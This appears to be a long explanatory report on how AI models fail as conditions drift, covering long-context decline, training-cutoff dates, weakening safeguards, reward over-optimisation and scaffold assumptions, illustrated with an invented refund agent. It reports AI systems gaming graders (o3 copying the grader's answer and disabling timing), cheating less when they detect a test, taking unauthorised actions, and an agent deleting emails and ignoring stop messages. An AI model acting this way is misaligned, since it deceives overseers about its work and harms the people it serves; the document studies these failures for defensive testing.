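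At 512,000 tokens, even leading models that were nearly perfect at recall often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the state-tracking tasks. Yen and colleagues had instructed the models not to solve these tasks with code. An agent that can run a program can easily avoid this weakness, as long as it keeps the running total in the program.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight context lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points with each doubling. Beyond that, some kept declining gradually and others dropped sharply. When the length doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's overall score fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7's fell from 30.1 to 7.0.

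Some of these cliffs may come from a fixed limit. If an input was too long for a model's context window, the test software removed text from the middle, which could delete the fact the model had to find. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results mix fixed and learned limits, so a cliff in them is not good evidence of an abrupt learned limit unless the whole input fitted in the window.

Longer inputs can also lead to more invented answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on documents generated from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions concerned people or things that did not appear in the documents. At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model exceeded 10%. Only 11 of the 35 models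 could take the longest inputs, so the groups are not quite comparable. But individual models also got worse. GLM 4.5's overall accuracy, for example, fell from about 97% at 32,000 tokens to about 87% at 128,000.

A model restricted to a fixed set of answers can still lose accuracy on long texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that can only choose among given options, much as a refund agent might choose to pay, refuse or pass a case to staff. On one set of long texts, its accuracy was 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% at around 20,000. Like ordinary language models, it also made least use of evidence in the middle of the text. At 100 tokens a message, 20,000 tokens is about 200 messages, while the refund agent's tests stop at 120.

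### The date

A language model's training cutoff is the date of the most recent text in its training data. The current date is an obvious drifting quantity, because it moves one day further from the cutoff every day. Nothing inside the model changes with it, so the model can learn the current date only from its input or a tool.

Even a model's training cutoff is less definite than it sounds. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs suppliers announce, the cutoffs models give when asked, and estimates from tests of what the models know. For Claude Sonnet 4, the supplier announced January 2025, but the model answered April 2024. The tests found that its knowledge changed at two points, February 2023 and December 2024. A model's answer is therefore an unreliable source for the cutoff date in a register.

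Most operators put the current date in the prompt. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that this corrects a model's answer when it is asked for the current year, but mostly doesn't change the year implied by its choice of verb tense. They measured the implied year by having models continue phrases such as "In 2021 there". If the most likely next word is "was", the model has treated 2021 as the past, and if it is "is" or "will", as the present or future. The implied current year is the point at which the most likely word switches from the past tense to the present or future. Across 13 models without conversational training, it was on average within ten months of the training cutoff.

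van Adrichem and colleagues then put a different year in the prompt, trying 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A small model that they had trained to use such prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied the right year only 1.7% of the time. Retraining on text with shifted dates worked only for targets fairly close to the original year. Directly editing the model's internal numbers could change either the stated year or the implied one, but not both at once.

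They did not test whether the implied year affects practical decisions. It could matter to the refund agent, which decides whether a purchase falls within the return period. Even with the date in the prompt, the agent may count the days correctly but still treat an order placed after its training cutoff as a mistake or fraud. van Adrichem and colleagues mention reports of models refusing requests because they had the date wrong. The company can check for this by running the same refund request with every date moved forward by one, two and four years.

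### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company does not explain the cause. One plausible explanation is that long conversations are rare in safety training.

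In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of danger in the conversation. It had also added "safety summaries", short notes that carry such signs into later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

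These gains come from OpenAI's own tests, which it built around difficult cases, and it did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe. The figures also don't show at what length the remaining failures occur.

Outside testers have found a similar weakness in several suppliers' chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), written with specialists at Stanford, covers how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. The testers found that the chatbots often responded appropriately to brief, clear messages, but that safeguards weakened during longer conversations. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, according to Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025). Common Sense Media campaigns for children,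 and its summary does not quantify the decline.

A larger study found that a safeguard can fail after a single follow-up. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 conversations in which a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it at home and asks about medication. In two more messages, the user pursues the same aim in other ways, for example by asking what dose doctors usually give. They tested eight models on all 500 conversations. The share of unsafe responses rose from 26.4% after the first message to 63.0% after the second, then fell to 53.1% after the third. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe response, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. That share ranged from 24.4% to 96.2% across models.

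Three messages are too few for length to be the cause. More likely, each safeguard responded to the wording of the first request and not to the aim behind it. A test in which a refund agent refuses an unjustified claim once therefore shows little. The tester should ask again in different words before spending money on very long conversations.

Another approach is to record when the failure happens. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a simulated patient talks to a chatbot for up to 20 turns, moving from everyday worries towards requests the chatbot should decline, and the test records the turn of the first breach. That turn number is closer to a limit than a pass rate is. However, the pressure on the chatbot grows as the conversation gets longer, so the turn number alone can't show whether pressure or length caused the breach. A tester could separate the two by keeping the final request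 the same and changing only the number of harmless messages before it.

### Gradual decline or sudden failure

Monitoring accuracy gives a useful warning only if the decline is gradual, so it matters which pattern is more common.

The best-known study of ageing in conventional models is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from fields such as medicine, transport and finance, then measured how the models' errors changed over time. Performance got worse in 91% of cases. Some models declined steadily, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Different types of model could age differently even when trained on the same data. For language models, *TIME* (2026) cites work from 2021 showing that performance falls on text written after the training period.

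Newer experiments suggest why gradual decline and sudden failure can be hard to tell apart. In Liu's tests, the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention on the correct statement fell gradually, but the model got almost every code right until that share reached about 35%. Errors then rose steeply. If the same model faces many different questions, each will pass its own threshold at a different length, so average accuracy will decline smoothly and can hide sudden failures on the cases that matter to an operator.

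Accuracy can also fall steeply without a threshold. Suppose a model follows a series of changes and has a 99.9% chance of handling each one correctly, with one mistake enough to spoil the answer. After n changes, its chance of being right is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% after 100 changes, 67% after 400 and 20% after 1,600. The decline is gradual, but a team that tested only at 100 and 1,600 changes would think it had found a sudden drop. Because there is no natural limit in a case like this, the team has to choose the lowest accuracy it can accept and work out how many changes it takes for the model to fall to that level.

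Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to plot. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The refund agent could similarly keep its overall accuracy while giving the same few explanations for all its refusals. Counting how often each decision and each explanation occurs would reveal this with little extra effort.

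### Finding the bend by changing one quantity

The most direct way to find a learned limit is to change one drifting quantity while holding everything else constant, as the astronomers did with the star's temperature. Doubling the quantity at each step covers a wide range with few tests. A team could test the refund agent on conversations of 30, 60, 120, 240 and 480 messages.

The task has to stay the same at every conversation length. If the longer conversations also involved more complicated claims, a fall in accuracy could come from the complexity. The team could take 200 refund cases with known correct decisions and write each one as a conversation of 30 messages. It could then insert extra messages to make longer versions, without changing the facts, the company's rules or the final request.

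Liu's results suggest making at least two versions of each longer conversation. One contains neutral messages, such as thanks and remarks about the weather. The other contains details that could be mistaken for the right answer, such as an earlier order from the same customer or an amount the customer later corrects. If accuracy falls only in the second version, shortening the conversation will help less than removing or labelling the outdated facts. Because models make least use of the middle of a text, the order number and other key facts should also appear at the start in some test cases and in the middle or near the end in others.

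With 200 cases and a true accuracy of 95%, chance can move the measured accuracy by about 3 points in either direction. A drop from 95% to 93% could therefore easily be chance, but a drop to 85% almost certainly reflects a real change. Using the same 200 cases at every length makes comparisons more precise, because an unusually hard case then affects the results at every length equally.

The team then plots accuracy against length, giving each doubling the same width, and finds where the line bends, either by eye or by fitting two straight lines and seeing where they meet. Suppose the agent does well up to 120 messages and badly at 240. The next test should be at about 170, halfway between them in doublings. If the agent passes there, 170 becomes the highest tested value, and the time left rises from 2 years to log₂(170 / 30), or about 2.5 years.

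At 100 tokens a message, testing one case at all five lengths takes 93,000 tokens, and the 480-message version uses more than half of them (48,000). Testing two versions of 200 cases takes about 37 million tokens. A team with a smaller budget can start at 240 messages, then try longer or shorter tests depending on the result.

Before trusting a bend, the team should check that the serving software passed the whole prompt to the model, since a default limit on prompt length can produce the same pattern. It should also record the exact version of the model, because an unannounced update by the supplier could move the bend. Bajaj lists such updates among the causes of silent failure.

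The same method works for other rows of the register. For the largest refund, the team can write four versions of the same complaint, with the product costing $500, $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000, and keep the refund due at the same share of the price. For dates, it can double the time since the training cutoff.

A team that finds a bend close to its current conditions can sometimes keep inputs below it instead of getting a better model. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when frequent compaction kept their contexts short. The compaction summaries have to retain whatever the task depends on, so the team should test with compaction switched on.

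### Different bends for different tasks and models

The input length at which a model's performance drops on one task may not reliably predict where it drops on another. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2's score for retrieving facts fell from 88 to 47 when they extended the range of input lengths from 128,000 tokens to a million. Over the same extended range, it scored 98 for learning from examples in the prompt. To retrieve facts, the model must pick out a few specific items, and a longer text usually contains more items that resemble them. When many examples show the same pattern, missing a few does less harm.

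The point at which accuracy starts to fall also differs between models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's accuracy did not measurably decline up to 32,000 tokens but fell beyond that. Jev had lost a fifth of its accuracy by 20,000 tokens, though on different questions. A supplier's published result for a fact-finding test therefore can't replace a test on the company's own refund cases.

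Some evidence supports the hope that larger models will make this work unnecessary because they generalise further beyond their training data. The strongest models in the tests by Yen and colleagues found facts almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens. When Huang and colleagues extended the range to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5% of its score, against an average of 24.3%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also tended to lose less.

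But a newer model may handle a million tokens because its developers trained it on texts of that length, as the EngGPT2 results would suggest, and not because it can handle texts longer than those it trained on. Suppliers seldom publish their training lengths, so outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right. The findings on reasoning also conflict. Yen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length often did worse than the basic versions they came from, partly because they reached their output limit before producing an answer.

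Comparisons within model families give little sign that size alone is enough. When van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year in the prompt, the implied year followed correctly in 36% of cases for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, 1% for the 9-billion version and 53% for the 27-billion version. In Gemma 3, the 4-billion version did better than the 27-billion version. Roig found that a model's family predicted its resistance to inventing answers better than its size did.

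There is good evidence that newer models have extended many learned limits, but only weak evidence that any model is free of them. The practical value of a new model depends on whether its limits are extended faster than its operating conditions change. If the refund agent's conversations double in length every year, a replacement that can handle conversations four times as long gives the company two more years, if the company's own tests confirm the improvement.

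## Reward functions that hold only within a range

A reward function can rank ordinary behaviour correctly and still give its highest score to behaviour that nobody wants. This does no harm until a model becomes capable enough, or trains for long enough, to find that behaviour. The condition that changes is therefore the strength of the optimisation, which increases with each new model or larger training budget even if the reward function stays the same.

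Suppose the company behind the invented refund agent trains it with a reward model, which scores each reply by predicting the customer's rating. Among ordinary replies, high ratings mostly go with correct decisions, because customers like clear and accurate answers. But the replies with the highest predicted ratings may be those that give refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. In that case, optimisation would make the agent clearer at first, then too generous with refunds as it continued.

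### Why the score and the goal part

Random error in a proxy is not enough to cause this. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Picking the top-scoring answer selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The share of the improvement in the score that is real is

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

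If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. The score overstates the improvement, but selecting more strictly by score still never makes the answers worse.

True quality usually falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes outside the range of the reward model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. Other models have learned limits like this one, but here training pushes behaviour towards the limit.

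### The curves and their peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

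They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. In both cases the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from where they started. With d as its square root, the true reward followed

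best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy goes wrong. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The logarithm is natural.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd and the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

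With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and the true reward is about 1.16. Generating about 43 times as many answers would make the chosen one slightly worse, although its proxy score would probably be higher.

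For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = 2.72 when α = 1 and β = 0.5. If β were 0.4, the peak would be at 4.48, or 65% further. The same proportional change in β would move the best-of-n peak by only 25%. A team that estimates β from the early part of a training run could therefore be badly wrong about when to stop, and should measure the true reward throughout the run.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. A KL penalty, a common safeguard that lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, had the same effect on the true reward as stopping earlier.

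They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh judgements and training a new reward model partway through. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, k rounds put the peak k times as far away. Both assumptions are untested, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

### What later work confirms and what it limits

The true reward also rises and then falls in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence that a peak exists is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

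In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak true reward depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used the reward models to choose from up to 8,192 answers. The peak true reward grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

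Their theory also suggests that the amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow in step with log M, so ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more units. The exact form is again uncertain, because log M without the square root fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or actual policy training.

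The biggest limitation of the original curves is that the experiments used a model in place of human judges. The experiments therefore could not detect that human judges can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

### Abrupt changes in behaviour

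With some flawed rewards, behaviour changes suddenly, rather than performance rising and falling smoothly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones.

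They raised the agents' capability in four ways: networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, longer training, finer control over actions, and more accurate observations. With five of the nine rewards, agents with larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of these cases the drop was abrupt.

In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway. The true goal included short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp, because this can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone drives at 24 metres a second, the average is 24. If it stops and the others speed up to 27, the average is 540/21, or about 25.7, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

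This may also explain why the change is abrupt. A car cannot partly merge, so once a network can learn that stopping increases its reward, there is no intermediate behavior. At these thresholds, the proxy reward rose sharply as the true reward fell. A sudden improvement in a training score is therefore a good reason to check what the model is doing.

A high correlation between the proxy and the goal gave little protection. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two remained positively correlated even after training had driven the true reward down. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, but each of the three detectors they reported did little better than guessing on at least one task.

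Pan and colleagues found that larger models exploited flawed rewards more, while Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results may not conflict. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, at equal distances from the starting point, and some of the flaws Pan and colleagues built in required strategies that a small network could not carry out. A larger model is riskier if the reward contains a loophole that only a capable model can use.

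### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. Developers now train models heavily on coding tasks that automatic tests can mark, and these tests have loopholes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program. The code o3 wrote found the answer the grader had already worked out and returned it instead of computing the answer itself. It also disabled part of the timing.

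METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

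o3 received no reward for its score on METR's tests, so its behaviour there is only indirect evidence about training. A comparison of two related models gives a better indication. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded exploits in 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the rate for DeepSeek-V3, from which the company made R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, was 0.6%. That is one pair of models on one benchmark, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling rates from different tests. The same benchmark found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks, so a strong model need not cheat.

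Controlled training experiments give more direct evidence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on a proxy reward and used the true reward only for measurement. Most off-the-shelf models did not learn to cheat. Several did if earlier fine-tuning had prepared them for it, though Llama 3.1 8B never did. Whether a model exploits a loophole can therefore depend on what it has already learned.

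Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments from its own production training. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse elsewhere, sabotaging safety research in 12% of the cases tested. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports some of this wider effect in training outside Anthropic. A flawed reward for one task can therefore damage behaviour on tasks where the reward was sound.

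More recent models still look for loopholes when the work is hard enough. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models new coding problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the disk for hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, so a team that tests only easy tasks may underestimate how often models look for loopholes. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers.

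*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Stronger optimisation doesn't inevitably bring more cheating, because developers can repair the rewards at the same time.

These repairs can take weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by 1 September, though some high-risk environments had not.

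### Time limits inside a reward

Rewards often contain an assumption about time. Many reinforcement-learning systems value later rewards less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If every reward is 1, the discounted sum of rewards is 1/(1 − γ), which roughly measures how many steps ahead the training takes into account. With γ = 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps.

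Suppose the refund agent takes one step a minute and was trained with γ = 0.99. A consequence at the end of a 2-hour run, 120 steps ahead, has 30% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 0.8% at the end of an 8-hour run. As runs get longer, the agent could make more early choices that cause trouble hours later, because training gave it almost no reason to avoid them. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount, and the total reward stays finite as long as every run ends.

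Training also usually ends each run, or episode, after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with a tiny game. An agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 at every step. Jumping at the last moment is the best strategy if the game ends right after the jump, but if the game runs for ten more steps, the total is 1 − 10 = −9.

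They found the same behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that had 300 time steps to travel as far as possible. When it knew how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

A common programming mistake causes a related problem. Many learning methods update the value of a situation using the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. That estimate should be zero when the robot falls, because nothing comes next. Programs often also set it to zero when time runs out, even though the robot could have carried on. Pardo and colleagues corrected this by keeping the estimated future value whenever a time limit ended the episode. With this change, the robot trained on 200-step episodes but could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

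Short training episodes are therefore safe only if the reward accounts for what happens afterwards. If the refund agent's training conversations stop at 40 messages and it is rewarded for closing cases, it might learn to close them by promising a callback in message 39. The team can check for this by continuing the conversation for another 40 messages. Evaluations built for short runs can miss the same problem.

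### Graders that run out of room

A grader with a maximum score can stop separating good work from excellent work as answers improve. With a simple pass or fail, if half of all answers pass, two answers chosen at random get different marks 50% of the time. If 99% pass, they get different marks about 2% of the time. The passing answers may still vary greatly in quality, but they all get the same mark.

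A ceiling can also hide cheating. METR could look for suspiciously high scores on its AI research tasks, but many of its software tasks were scored either 0 or 1, so a cheat and an honest solution both scored 1. METR therefore had another model read the runs and flag suspicious ones for people to check.

Tests can accept wrong answers if they are incomplete and reject correct ones if they are faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, partly because many of its tasks might reject a correct solution. If 5% of a grader's tasks reject correct solutions, an honest model can score at most 95%. Training that pushes the score higher teaches the model to satisfy the faulty tests, so the team should work out the highest score an honest model can reach before training starts.

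Testers can deliberately set tasks that have no honest solution to see whether a system cheats. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. This was lower than for any earlier Claude model. A refund team could similarly test its agent with claims that no reading of the rules allows, and count how many it pays.

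### The over-optimisation test

A team can find where a proxy reward stops working by optimising it harder than it plans to in production and comparing it with an independent measure not used in training. Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to start because it needs no training run.

For the refund agent, the proxy is the predicted customer rating, and the independent measure is a specialist's judgement of whether the refund decision was correct. The team generates 1,024 replies to each of 200 cases, selects the top-rated reply from groups of different sizes, and has specialists check the winners. The results might look like this (all figures invented):

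| Replies to choose from | d | Predicted rating out of 5 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 85% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 4.4 | 88% |
| 64 | 1.78 | 4.5 | 89% |
| 256 | 2.13 | 4.6 | 87% |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 4.7 | 81% |

As the number of replies increases, the predicted rating keeps rising, while accuracy levels off and then falls. With 200 cases, the differences between 88%, 89% and 87% could easily be chance, but the fall to 81% probably isn't. The team should choose from 16 replies, because accuracy is about as good as with 64, the system generates only a quarter as many replies, and there is more margin before accuracy falls.

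The margin depends on the scale used to measure it. If accuracy still holds at 256 replies and the team uses 16, the margin is a factor of 16 when measured in replies, but only about 1.6 when measured in d, the model's distance from its starting point. The larger figure is misleading because a modest amount of reinforcement learning can move a model further than a huge number of extra replies.

For the same reason, the team can't use the same value of d for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result. The relationship between the proxy score and the true reward was more similar across the two methods. It is therefore reasonable to pause training for a first check when the predicted rating reaches 4.4, but it would not be safe to stop checking after that.

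The team then trains a copy of the agent past the planned end, saving versions along the way. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) did this for agents that try to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. It trained agents with four versions of the reward for 1,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps in unfamiliar environments. With a bonus for finishing quickly, success in those environments peaked at 90% but fell to 75% by the end. It fell for all four rewards while success in the training environments stayed high, so a team watching only the training score would have kept the last version.

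### What an independent measure costs

An audit of six rows of 200 cases needs 1,200 specialist reviews. The refund agent's staff can currently take 50 extra cases an hour, so the audit would use 24 hours of that spare capacity, which will be gone in six months. A team should therefore run the first audit early and later repeat only the rows near the point where accuracy levels off.

The tasks where a proxy is most likely to go wrong are also the hardest to check. A report from METR (2026) found that agents do best on work where progress is easy to verify and much worse on work that needs strategic judgement. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* also notes that longer test tasks are becoming more expensive to build and validate. As agents take on longer and more open-ended work, optimisation will get stronger and independent measures will become more expensive.

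The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an easy check, which is to split the preference data in half and train a reward model on each half. Developers use the first reward model to train the AI model and the second to test the result. If the first reward model's score rises while the second's falls, the AI model is exploiting errors specific to the first. But if the judges behind both halves liked overlong answers, both reward models will share that preference and the check will not detect it.

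Reading a sample of what the grader receives can also catch simple mistakes. Anthropic accidentally exposed models' private reasoning to the reward function in 8% of its training environments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed this. If 8% of samples show a fault, the chance that 100 contain none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000, but the person checking them must still know what to look for.

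### When the independent measure has limits too

Any measure can fail once a team optimises against it, even if it is never used in training. If a team tests ten saved versions of a model on 100 cases each, and all ten have a true success rate of 85%, the best score will average about 90% by luck alone. Choosing that version is a form of best-of-n with n = 10. The team should retest it on new cases and report only that result.

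Comparing two imperfect detectors can help estimate how many cases both missed. METR compared its search for high scores with its monitoring model on the same set of runs. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the monitor alone found two more, and the score search alone found one. If the methods were independent, the standard estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low if subtle cheating escapes both methods.

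A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Even so, a low cheating rate in an obvious test may not hold in ordinary use. The refund team should take its test cases from real conversations and leave out anything that marks them as tests.

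Penalising detected cheating in training makes the detector part of the reward. METR warns that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses, and prefers fixing the loophole in the scoring code. Anthropic added a monitor to its training environments, but modified it to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Whichever approach a team takes, it should keep at least one measure of the model's behaviour out of training.

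After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote in its review of the incidents that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which a security exercise is set up wrongly and cannot be solved within the permitted scope, so the only correct outcome is for the model to give up.

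## Limits in agent scaffolds and human procedures

Developers add many parts of a scaffold to make up for the current model's weaknesses. Each of these parts depends on an assumption about the model, which a better model can make false without any change to the scaffold's code. The procedures for people who supervise an agent also depend on assumptions, such as how many requests for help will arrive in an hour.

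### Parts that outlive their reasons

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it came close to filling its context window. The company's engineers added context resets to the scaffold, which cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a note on the work so far. When they ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, so the resets were no longer useful but still added tokens, delay and complexity to every run.

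The same account gives an example involving access tokens, the digital keys that let a program use another service. In an early design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same place these keys were kept, so an attacker who planted instructions in something Claude read might have obtained them. Limiting each key to a few operations is an obvious precaution, but it assumes the model can't do much with them, which becomes less certain as models improve. Anthropic instead put the keys where the code can't reach them and had a separate program use them on the agent's behalf, a protection that doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

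An outdated restriction on a key is harder to notice than an outdated reset, which wastes effort and raises the bill. The restriction no longer protects anyone, but there is no sign of this until someone is harmed. Nobody can calculate the margin in advance either, because there is no measure of how much a model could do with a given key.

The invented refund agent could have the same weakness if its spending cap applies to each payment. That cap works if the agent settles every claim with one payment, as the first model always did. A later model might pay a large claim in two parts, perhaps because customers like getting some money early, and the total could exceed the cap even if neither payment did. A cap on the total paid for each order would work however many payments the model made.

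Many scaffolds pass every tool result through the model's context, on the assumption that the model needs to read all of it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter these results raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but the result suggests that an outdated part of a scaffold can make a model less accurate as well as slower.

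### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told. The agent, which ran on the popular open-source scaffold OpenClaw, began deleting emails without permission and ignored several messages telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

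Yue explained that the same request had worked well on a small practice inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The drifting quantity was the amount of email, and the test on the practice inbox used too little of it to reach the limit.

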